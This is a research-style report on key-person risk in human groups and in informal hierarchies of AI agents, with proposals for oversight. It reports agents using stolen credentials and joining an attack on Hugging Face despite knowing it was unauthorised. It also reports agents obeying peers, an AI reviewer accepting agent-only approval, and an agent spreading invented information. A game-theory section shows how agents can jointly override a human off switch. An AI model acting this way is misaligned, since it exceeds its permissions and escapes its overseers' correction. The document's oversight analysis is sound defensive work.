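Open-source software offers much better measurements, because anyone can read the code and the history of who changed it. A project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before the project was in serious trouble. The idea is older than the term. In 1994, a Python user asked the programming language's mailing list what would happen if its creator, Guido van Rossum, disappeared, because businesses were reluctant to rely on a language that depended on one person.

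Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate the number in two stages. They first decide who knows each file well enough to maintain it. Each developer gets a score for each file they have worked on,

score = 3.293 + 1.098F + 0.164D − 0.321 ln(1 + C),

where F is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise, D is the number of changes they have made to it, and C is the number of changes by everyone else. A developer counts as an author of the file if their score is at least 3.293 and more than 75% of the highest score for that file.

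Suppose Alice created a file and has changed it 10 times, while Bob has changed it 5 times. Alice scores 5.46 and Bob 3.34, which is 61% of Alice's score, so only Alice is an author. If Bob had made 15 changes, Alice would score 5.14 and Bob 4.98, and both would be authors.

The second stage simulates targeted removal. The program removes the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and stops when fewer than half of the files still have an author. The truck factor is the number of developers removed. If Alice is the only author of 45 files out of 100 and Bob is the only author of 20, removing Alice leaves 55 files with an author, and removing Bob as well leaves 35. The truck factor is then 2, even if dozens of other people have contributed.

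Of the 133 popular projects that Avelino and colleagues examined, 34% had a truck factor of 1 and another 31% had a truck factor of 2. The highest was 57, for the Linux operating system. The result can depend heavily on which files one counts. Homebrew, a program that installs other software, had a truck factor of 250 counting the thousands of short installation recipes written by its users, but 2 for its core.

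The researchers also asked developers whether their projects would be in trouble without the people the calculation had identified. Developers from 24 projects agreed, those from 6 partly agreed and those from 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. Two projects had already survived such a loss. Some developers pointed out that authorship is a poor measure of what people still know. One said that even the author of old code has to approach it with "essentially fresh eyes". When asked what would soften the loss of key developers, respondents mentioned documentation most often.

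### How often projects recover

Many open source projects do not find a replacement when they lose a key developer. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) followed 1,932 popular projects, of which 57% had a truck factor of 1 and 25% a truck factor of 2. A project counted as recovered if it gained at least one new developer important enough to enter the truck factor calculation. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on a much larger set that included many less-popular projects.

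| | Avelino and colleagues (2019) | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all their main developers at least once | 16% | 90% |
| Share of those that recovered | 41% | 27% |
| Recoveries that relied on one new main developer | 86% | 96% |

Popularity probably explains part of the gap between 16% and 90%, since a widely used project has more people willing to maintain it. The studies also define losses differently. Avelino and colleagues counted developers as gone only if somebody else was still changing the code at least a year later, so they would not have counted a project where all work ended when its only developer stopped. Nourry and colleagues appear to count such projects.

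In the 2019 data, projects that did not recover still typically received another 126 changes from minor contributors after their main developers had left. Some may have lost their developers because the software was finished or had gone out of fashion, in which case the departures were a result of the decline and not its cause. The projects that did recover were younger than the rest in the 2019 data but older in the 2024 data.

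Recovery was also slow. In the 2019 study, about two thirds of the new main developers arrived within a year of the loss, and most of the others took up to three years. Nearly half of the recovered projects had help from people who had never contributed before the loss, so a list of the existing members would not have included every possible successor.

Avelino and colleagues surveyed 33 of the successors. About half said they had stepped in because they used the software themselves, and the most common obstacle was lack of time. 19% had trouble getting permission to change the official version, in some cases because the people who could grant it had disappeared. Anyone may legally copy open-source code and continue the work under a new name, but users then have to find the new version and decide whether to trust it. A successor to an AI hub might likewise have all the files it needs but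 no permission to change the copy that everybody uses.

### Scientists who lost a star colleague

Developers usually choose when to leave, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their departure from the reasons for it. Sudden deaths avoid this problem. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They tracked 5,267 of the scientists' co-authors at American medical schools and matched almost all of them with researchers whose own star co-author was still alive. The matched researchers had similar career lengths and publication records before the death, and had worked with their star about as often and as recently.

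After a star died, co-authors' output fell by about 8%, weighting each paper by how often its journal was cited. Excluding papers written with the star, it fell by about 5%, so the loss of joint papers explains only part of the decline. The effect became clear only after three or four years, and output showed no sign of recovering. This is striking because most of these collaborations were no longer active, with an average of more than nine years since the last joint paper.

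Azoulay and colleagues tested whether the stars had mattered as gatekeepers who could help their colleagues get money and contacts. If so, co-authors should have lost more when the star had ties to the panels that award government research grants, or linked many scientists who were otherwise unconnected. Neither group lost significantly more. Co-authors who worked on topics very similar to the star's did lose more, and there were signs that those whose star was especially highly cited did too. The researchers conclude that the stars had been an irreplaceable source of ideas, although they could not rule out every kind of gatekeeping, such as influence over journal editors.

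The stars' positions in the network therefore predicted poorly how much damage their deaths caused. The loss was also modest, since the co-authors still produced well over 90% of what they would otherwise have published. Many of the co-authors had their own laboratories and grants, so the decline probably reflects the loss of a valued source of ideas. A group that relies on one member for daily instructions could suffer far more.

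Azoulay and others later looked beyond co-authors, comparing the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields. After a star died, collaborators published less in the star's subfields, but scientists who had not worked with the star published more. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and a disproportionate number of their papers became highly cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star's leadership while the star was alive. A removal test that measured only the members who depended on a hub would miss this kind of gain, which came from people who had not worked with the star.

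### Teams that improved after an absence

A group can also benefit from losing its star for a while. In *Dancing with the stars*, Chen and Garg (2018) used injuries in American professional basketball to study how teams cope without their best players. They argue that a team with a star tends to build its play around that person because this is simpler than learning how all the players might combine. The team then overlooks other ways of playing that might work better, until an injury forces it to look for them.

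*The Benefits of Losing a Star Employee (Temporarily)* (2018), a summary of the study, reports that in data from 1991 to 2015, teams did worse while an injured star was away, but did better on average after the star returned than before the injury. According to David Epstein's book *Inside the Box*, quoted in *When the star returned from injury* (2026), the star acted as a hub before the injury and received the ball much more often than anyone else. During the absence, the other players passed among themselves more and shared the shots more evenly, and they kept some of these habits when the star returned.

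The same page mentions a similar effect among commuters. When a strike closed London Underground stations for two days in 2014, some passengers found better routes to work and kept using them, saving a combined 1,500 hours each working day.

Chen and Garg suggest that companies occasionally send their stars away on training courses. Like Google's planned outages, this would expose dependence on one member while that member can still return, and it could also leave the group with better habits. But teams in the study did worse while their star was away and improved only when they had both the new routines and the returning star, so the study is not evidence that teams are better off without their stars. A team that loses its star permanently goes through the disruption but never gets that combination. Basketball teams also play often and learn quickly whether a new approach works, while a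 research group may have to wait years.

### When the key member can be copied

These human groups lost several things at once, but a group that loses an AI agent can lose some of them and keep the rest. No study has measured these losses separately for an AI hub that failed partway through its work, so the comparison below relies on how such agents operate and on the partial evidence from earlier sections.

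| What the group may lose | When a person leaves | When an agent's run ends |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Leaves with the person | A fresh copy has it, if the model is still in service |
| Shared notes | Stay behind | Stay behind |
| Working context | Mostly leaves with the person | Survives if someone saved the record of the run |
| Credentials | The organisation can usually reissue them | May expire with the run |
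| Standing with peers | A successor has to earn it | May pass to any agent that uses the same name |

Copying agents reduces the risk of losing general ability more than any other part of key-person risk. A star scientist's death permanently removes a rare talent, but a group of agents that all run on one model has no uniquely talented member to lose. In the Minecraft tests by Lu and colleagues, the lead agent's position mattered more than which model filled it. A group that runs on several models could still lose ability if only one member uses the strongest model. The nearest equivalent to a death in that group is the developer withdrawing the model, because no one outside the company can then start another copy.

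An agent's working context is the material its model can read at a given moment, such as its instructions, recent messages and the results of its actions. A person who runs the agents can save this context and give it to a fresh copy, which can then continue from almost the same point. This preserves more than a departing employee could hand over. Other agents usually cannot do this for a lost peer because they see only what it shared. PHASEONE[big] had to ask the message board's founder for its notes while the founder was still running.

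Passing on everything is not always wise either, because a copy that reads a mistaken hub's full record may repeat its mistakes. Passing on the raw evidence without the hub's conclusions would be safer in that case. Short summaries can also mislead by leaving out the doubts behind a conclusion, as in the AI Village.

The software evidence probably applies most directly to credentials. A replacement agent may understand the work perfectly but lack permission to write to a file, just as some successors in open-source projects could not change the official code. A company can normally restore an employee's access because it knows what the job requires. When an agent has become a hub informally, nobody may have noticed that the others depend on its permissions. Giving every copy the same permissions in advance would remove this risk but weaken security.

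How easily a group can replace a member's standing with peers may depend on what created it. Within a few problems, Leavitt's wheel groups accepted whoever sat at the centre, so an agent that takes over a position through which all messages pass would probably become the new hub quickly. If agents can write to anyone, they may instead follow a particular name because messages under that name have been reliable. A replacement then inherits that trust only if it keeps the old name, whether or not it has the knowledge that earned the trust.

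The benefits of losing a key member may transfer to AI agents less well than the costs. Outsiders revived scientific fields partly because they brought different ideas, which a new copy of the old hub's model is unlikely to do. Basketball teams improved because the players remembered what they had learned during the absence. Agents that start each task with an empty memory would lose those lessons and rely on the hub again when it returned.

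A truck factor for AI agents would therefore need a different calculation. File authorship is a poor measure of how much a group of copies depends on one member, since any copy can read a file and continue the work. A better method would be to list the essential tasks and count the agents that currently have both the access and the information to do each one. The program could then remove the agents that cover the most tasks until fewer than half of the tasks remained covered. If one agent holds the only password for six tasks out of ten, the truck factor is 1, whether the group has 5 copies of the model or 500. Administrators could look up which agents have access, but finding out which have the information would be harder, because an agent may not know which of its recent observations its peers lack.

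## What informal hierarchies do to human oversight

Informal hierarchies make AI agents harder to oversee, mainly because overseers can lose track of which agents make the decisions. Agents may also carry out a peer's request as though a person had approved it, and agents that would each accept correction can resist it as a group. A hub gives overseers a single place to watch and intervene, but only if they can find it and stop it without losing work the group needs. Tests on AI agents give some support to mapping dependencies and preparing replacements. The case for limiting any one agent's approvals, or for requiring human sign-off on new leaders, rests mostly on reasoning.

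### When the approved design no longer shows who decides

Suppose a company approves a team of coding agents in which a lead agent may release software and a testing agent may only write notes. After a few weeks, the lead releases whatever the testing agent recommends without further checks. The testing agent now decides what to release, but the lead still has the permission, and people still check the lead. If a bad release goes out, the records will list the lead as the approver, and replacing the lead will not fix the problem.

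Reid and colleagues distinguish two questions that investigators face after a failure: which agent caused it, and which person authorised that agent to act. Incomplete records can make the first question hard to answer, and sometimes it has no answer because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. They therefore suggest that organisations decide in advance who is responsible for each role or system, and link every agent to a named owner. A person has to be answerable because dismissal and legal liability mean nothing to an agent. But naming owners solves only part of the problem that Freeman described in supposedly leaderless human groups, because the testing agent's owner may not know that it has started deciding what the company releases.

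The agents of July 2026 departed completely from their approved design, because OpenAI had meant them to have no contact at all. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated, struggled to see who was in charge even with the records. They at first took "PHASEONE", the name of the most important early coordinator, for a phase in one of the agents' projects. They learned it was an agent only on their third visit to OpenAI, more than two weeks after the first.

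That was an extreme case, because the agents wrote in a cramped style of their own on a board that nobody had designed for messages. In some of the customer-service systems that Reid and colleagues examined, only one agent is active at a time, and it passes everything it knows to the next. The approved design probably still describes these systems well. It is most likely to become outdated when long-running agents share files and can choose whom to ask.

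### Requests that agents treat as instructions

An agent receives a peer's message as text, in much the same form as an instruction from a user. According to Reid and colleagues, training generally doesn't teach models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. An agent with a credential may therefore use it for any peer that asks. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts, files and lasting memory, sometimes trying to make them misbehave. Some agents also obeyed people who were not their owners, and unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. The study presents eleven selected cases, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

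OpenAI had trained agents to serve as subagents, which carry out tasks for an orchestrator. It believes this training played an important role in the agents' deference to other agents in July, according to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation. This is plausible, because an agent rewarded for doing what another agent asks may keep doing so even when the other agent has no authority.

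However, nobody has published a test of this explanation. Wijk and colleagues say only that agents "may have taken" their peers' requests to be instructions. One researcher told them that training in collaboration could explain the behaviour, but their investigation did not cover the cause. A direct test would be to train two versions of a model, one with subagent training and one without, and compare how often each obeys a peer that has no right to give orders.

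There is also evidence that the agents were not simply confused about who was in charge. Their original instructions clearly restricted how they could solve the task, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack on Hugging Face while recognising that it was outside their tasks and unethical. Labels showing who authorised each request would help an agent that mistakes a peer for its boss, but an agent that knows a request is unauthorised and goes along anyway needs a barrier it cannot waive, such as a credential that works only for approved purposes.

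Anderson points out that Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, though less seriously. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but this is unconfirmed. If subagent training explains most of the deference, developers can at least change that training. It would be more worrying if agents had learned more generally that joining forces helps them succeed, because many kinds of training could teach them that.

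AI systems that review other agents can make the same mistake about authority. In one case from July, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. Wijk and colleagues asked a second AI reviewer to check the first reviewer's account. The second reviewer replied that the account might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had obtained approval from the message board. Only other agents had given that approval, and none of them could authorise anything. A company that uses AI to audit its agents could therefore receive reports that treat an informal hierarchy's decisions as properly approved.

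Making agents more stubborn in general would be a poor solution. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigible agents, which accept correction from people entitled to give it, from submissive ones, which follow any instruction. The aim is to make agents less submissive without making them less corrigible, which the paper calls an unsolved problem. Anderson warns that training agents to resist exploitation by other agents may also make them hold more firmly to their current goals, which would make them harder for people to correct.

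### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

A group of agents can resist human correction even if every member would accept it alone. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves this for a simple model with two agents and one human overseer.

The model extends the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting has a value u that the person knows and the agent can only estimate. If the agent waits, the person approves with probability

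e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1),

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With β = 1, the person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time, and an action worth −1 about 27% of the time. Waiting therefore prevents most harmful actions but also loses some good ones.

The agent's estimate of u is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The agent prefers to wait when μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β, where β is larger when the person makes more mistakes. If σ and β both equal 1, this range is −0.5 to 0.5. Above the range the agent acts without asking, and below it the agent switches itself off. The agent is therefore more willing to wait when it is less sure of its estimate and when the person makes fewer mistakes.

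Now suppose two agents each control one advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ = β = 1. Each agent would wait for the manager if the other campaign did not exist, because 0.48 is below 0.5. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. In the table, "Acts" means that the agent launches its campaign and overrides the manager's off switch. Each cell lists agent 1's expected value, then agent 2's.

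| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected value from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching, because the manager can then no longer run only the other campaign. Once agent 1 has launched, agent 2 expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. Going back to waiting would then lower agent 1's expected value from −0.10 to −0.18. Both agents end up overriding the manager, and each expects a worse result than if both had waited.

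If agent 1 expects agent 2 to launch, its decision depends on how much its own campaign would add, which is 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. Agent 1's estimate of this amount has a mean of 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.384 and a variance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Under the rule for a single agent, agent 1 waits only if the mean is at most 0.32/2 = 0.16, so it launches. By the same calculation, both agents launching is a stable outcome whenever each values its own campaign at more than 0.3 and the other's at the corresponding negative amount. The problem is therefore not limited to agents that were barely willing to wait initially.

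The problem disappears if the two actions' values simply add up, because the other agent then contributes the same amount whatever the first agent does. But a small departure from this is enough to bring the problem back. Suppose running both campaigns gives a bonus of 0.15. An agent that values its own campaign at 0.4 will wait when alone, but it won't wait if it expects the other agent to launch, because the bonus raises the value of launching to 0.55, above the threshold of 0.5.

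The result depends on the assumptions that the agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and know each other's fixed beliefs. The agents can also override the off switch, so the problem would not arise if the manager's control were physically secure. Agrawal and colleagues do not model ranks among agents and leave hierarchies and communication to future work.

The model is still relevant to informal hierarchies, because the values of agents' actions rarely just add up when one agent relies on another's work. But if neither action is worth anything without the other, agents that accept correction when acting alone also accept it when acting together.

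A hub might help or hurt, depending on the agents' incentives. In an example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two countries' AI systems responding to a cyber threat. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. If one acts alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable, so a hub that both systems trusted could secure the better outcome by telling them to wait. In the advertising example, a request to wait would not be enough, since agent 1 would still gain by launching. The July agents' holds partly fit this pattern, because agents respected one hold when they expected to benefit and ignored others.

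Developers seldom test for such group effects. In August 2026, Anderson found only two multi-agent evaluations in the system cards that developers publish with their models. One was a set of basic capability tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone.

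### A hub as a place to watch and intervene

Watching a hub can save overseers a lot of reading. PHASEONE[big]'s assignments were a tiny fraction of the messages on the July board, but they covered the group's main projects up to 10 July, so reading them would have shown roughly what the group was trying to do. It would have shown much less about the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents led, so overseers who watch one hub need to keep checking that it is still the hub.

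An overseer can also correct a group through its hub, because true information spreads further from a central agent than from one at the edge. A wrong or captured hub is dangerous for the same reason, as the experiments on star-shaped groups showed. Overseers who rely on a hub's summaries can also be misled by its mistakes, so they should sometimes read what the other agents wrote.

Stopping an informal hub may not stop the activity it started in other agents. For orchestrators that launch their own subagents, Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which stopping the orchestrator also stops its subagents. An informal hub did not launch the agents that follow it, so there is no list of subagents to stop along with it. Time limits on every agent's run and caps on how many agents can run at once avoid this problem because they apply regardless of which agents follow which.

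A group may also find a substitute for lost coordinators, as the July agents did after theirs stopped. Anderson argues that repeatedly clearing out such groups will favour the most persistent and best hidden. The July agents' return to messaging after losing an earlier board is weak evidence for this, because the new board's founder seems to have had the idea independently. Such selection could still happen if developers trained new models on records of the groups that lasted longest. Overseers who remove a hub should also remove the reason the group formed, which in July was often an impossible task.

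How much stopping a hub harms legitimate work depends on what the hub provides. Overseers often have milder options, and Reid and colleagues recommend giving them the authority to pause a workflow, withdraw access to a tool or undo an action. If an outsider has taken control of the hub, withdrawing its credentials at once is probably worth the disruption. If the hub is only mistaken, a correction in the shared channel may do less damage, though it may come too late. The AI Village's operators eventually banned o3 after it had repeatedly spread invented information for months, and other agents had already acted on some of it.

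### What the official guidance recommends

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the August 2026 report by Reid and colleagues from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. It does not commit the government to anything. It offers a menu of controls and leaves each organisation to choose among them according to cost and risk. Several bear directly on informal hierarchies:

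- Narrower delegation: an agent that passes on a task also passes on only the permissions needed for that task.
- Repeated checks: a system verifies authority each time an agent takes a privileged action, as well as at the start of a task.
- Limits on reviewers' workload: if people receive more approval requests than they can examine properly, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers.
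- Tests of the reviewers: the organisation plants known errors among the requests and counts how many people catch.

The first two would limit what an agent could gain by persuading others to act for it. The last two address people's tendency to approve almost everything because the agents ask too often. Reid and colleagues also suggest reserving some decisions for people to keep them skilled and engaged.

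Much of this advice depends on one organisation controlling every agent. If a company's agents come to depend on a supplier's agent, the company cannot stop that agent or read its internal records. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations in this position agree on shared identities for agents and on records that each participant signs. On the open internet there may be no such agreement, so the safest course is to give outside agents no authority and check whatever they provide.

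The Gradient Institute's 2025 report, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, covers identifying risks and leaves their treatment to each organisation. It recommends testing whole groups in stages, from simulation to limited real use, because a group of safe agents can be unsafe. It also notes that a weak orchestrator can limit an entire system, since the agents under it usually cannot see the whole task. Any agent that receives a software update needs testing again. For an informal hierarchy, this suggests retesting the group whenever a hub's model changes, even if the hub's official role is minor. The two reports share their lead authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

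A third document, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* by Hammond and colleagues (2025), warned that groups of agents could develop "dangerous capabilities or goals that cannot be ascribed to any individual" (quoted in Anderson). This supports testing groups as well as their members, but it doesn't show which controls would work.

### Practical measures

The table lists six measures against the risks of informal hierarchies, with the closest test of each on AI agents. Two of the measures have no close equivalent in the experiments and incidents described so far.

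| Measure | Closest test on AI agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping dependencies from logs | Wijk and colleagues reconstructed activity on the July message board | They identified the main coordinators, slowly and with some errors |
| Planned absences | Dochkina removed hubs from groups of 32 | Quality recovered within one iteration |
| A limit on one agent's share of approvals | No close equivalent | – |
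| Named deputies | MA-Mesh moved roles away from faulty agents | Accuracy with faults was 50%, against 4% without failover |
| Mixed models | The AI Village used models from several companies | An invented contact list still spread |
| Human sign-off when authority passes | No close equivalent | – |

Mapping dependencies should come first, because the other measures are hard to target without knowing which agents are hubs. Reconstructing these dependencies afterwards can be expensive. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in computing credits in six days, or roughly $330 for each agent on the board, although this covered their whole investigation. Recording each handoff as it happens should be much cheaper. The records need a separate identity for every running copy, as Reid and colleagues recommend, because listing ten copies under one name could hide that nine of them depend on the tenth.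 Logs still show contact better than dependence, so overseers would need to test the agents on the map to learn which ones matter.

The natural next step is to plan absences, as Google did with its deliberate outages of Chubby. Some work would be lost, and the pause itself could cause an accident. Reid and colleagues recommend a related test in which engineers deliberately make agents unavailable, delay their responses or corrupt their output, ideally in a realistic test environment before deployment. Dochkina's experiment supports planned absences only indirectly, because it removed hubs once and did not examine whether repeated absences make a group less dependent on them.

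Limiting each agent's share of approvals would reduce the damage that a captured reviewer could do. If no agent may approve more than 25% of changes, a team needs at least four reviewers, and capturing one exposes at most a quarter of the approvals instead of all of them. But weaker reviewers would do more of the work. Suppose the best reviewer misses 5% of bad changes and the other three miss 10%. With the limit, the team misses 8.75% on average, compared with 5% if the best reviewer checked everything. The limit would therefore make ordinary mistakes more common but protect against a rarer disaster, so it makes most sense where one bad approval could do great harm.

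A limit on the number of approvals can also miss important influence. An agent that makes one crucial decision a week would be well within the limit. The limit would also miss indirect influence, for example if all four reviewers relied on the same agent's test results.

Naming a deputy for each hub has better support, at least where the agents also check each other's work, as they did in MA-Mesh. The deputy has to keep up with the hub's notes, which uses computing power even when nothing goes wrong. Giving the deputy the hub's credentials in advance would create a second target for attackers, so a person or a secure program could hold the credentials until the handover. Naming a deputy also makes an informal position official, which is mostly an advantage because the organisation then knows the position exists and can decide whether to keep it.

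Mixing models offers limited protection against shared mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Different models' mistakes are therefore far from independent, as the AI Village's experience also suggests. Running several models requires more testing and more suppliers, so it is probably best to start by using different models for the agents that check or replace a hub. Anderson similarly recommends that an AI monitor come from a different family of models than the agents it watches.

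Under human sign-off, a person would have to approve a new agent before it took over an important role. This need not mean many approvals. About six agents became prominent coordinators on the July board between 8 and 13 July, so a person would have considered roughly one succession a day, though approving every change of file owner would have taken far more work. Deciding when to ask for approval is harder, because informal authority has no official moment of transfer. An organisation could set a trigger, such as an agent starting to receive more than a tenth of all requests or gaining access that only the previous hub had.

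The person approving a successor must also check that it is suitable. Reid and colleagues' method of planting known errors could test whether they do, for example by including a few proposed successors with obviously unsuitable permissions. Delay is the main drawback, since a group may need a replacement within minutes while its overseer is asleep. One compromise is to let the successor continue routine work immediately but withhold the power to spend money, delete files or approve other agents' actions until a person approves the appointment.
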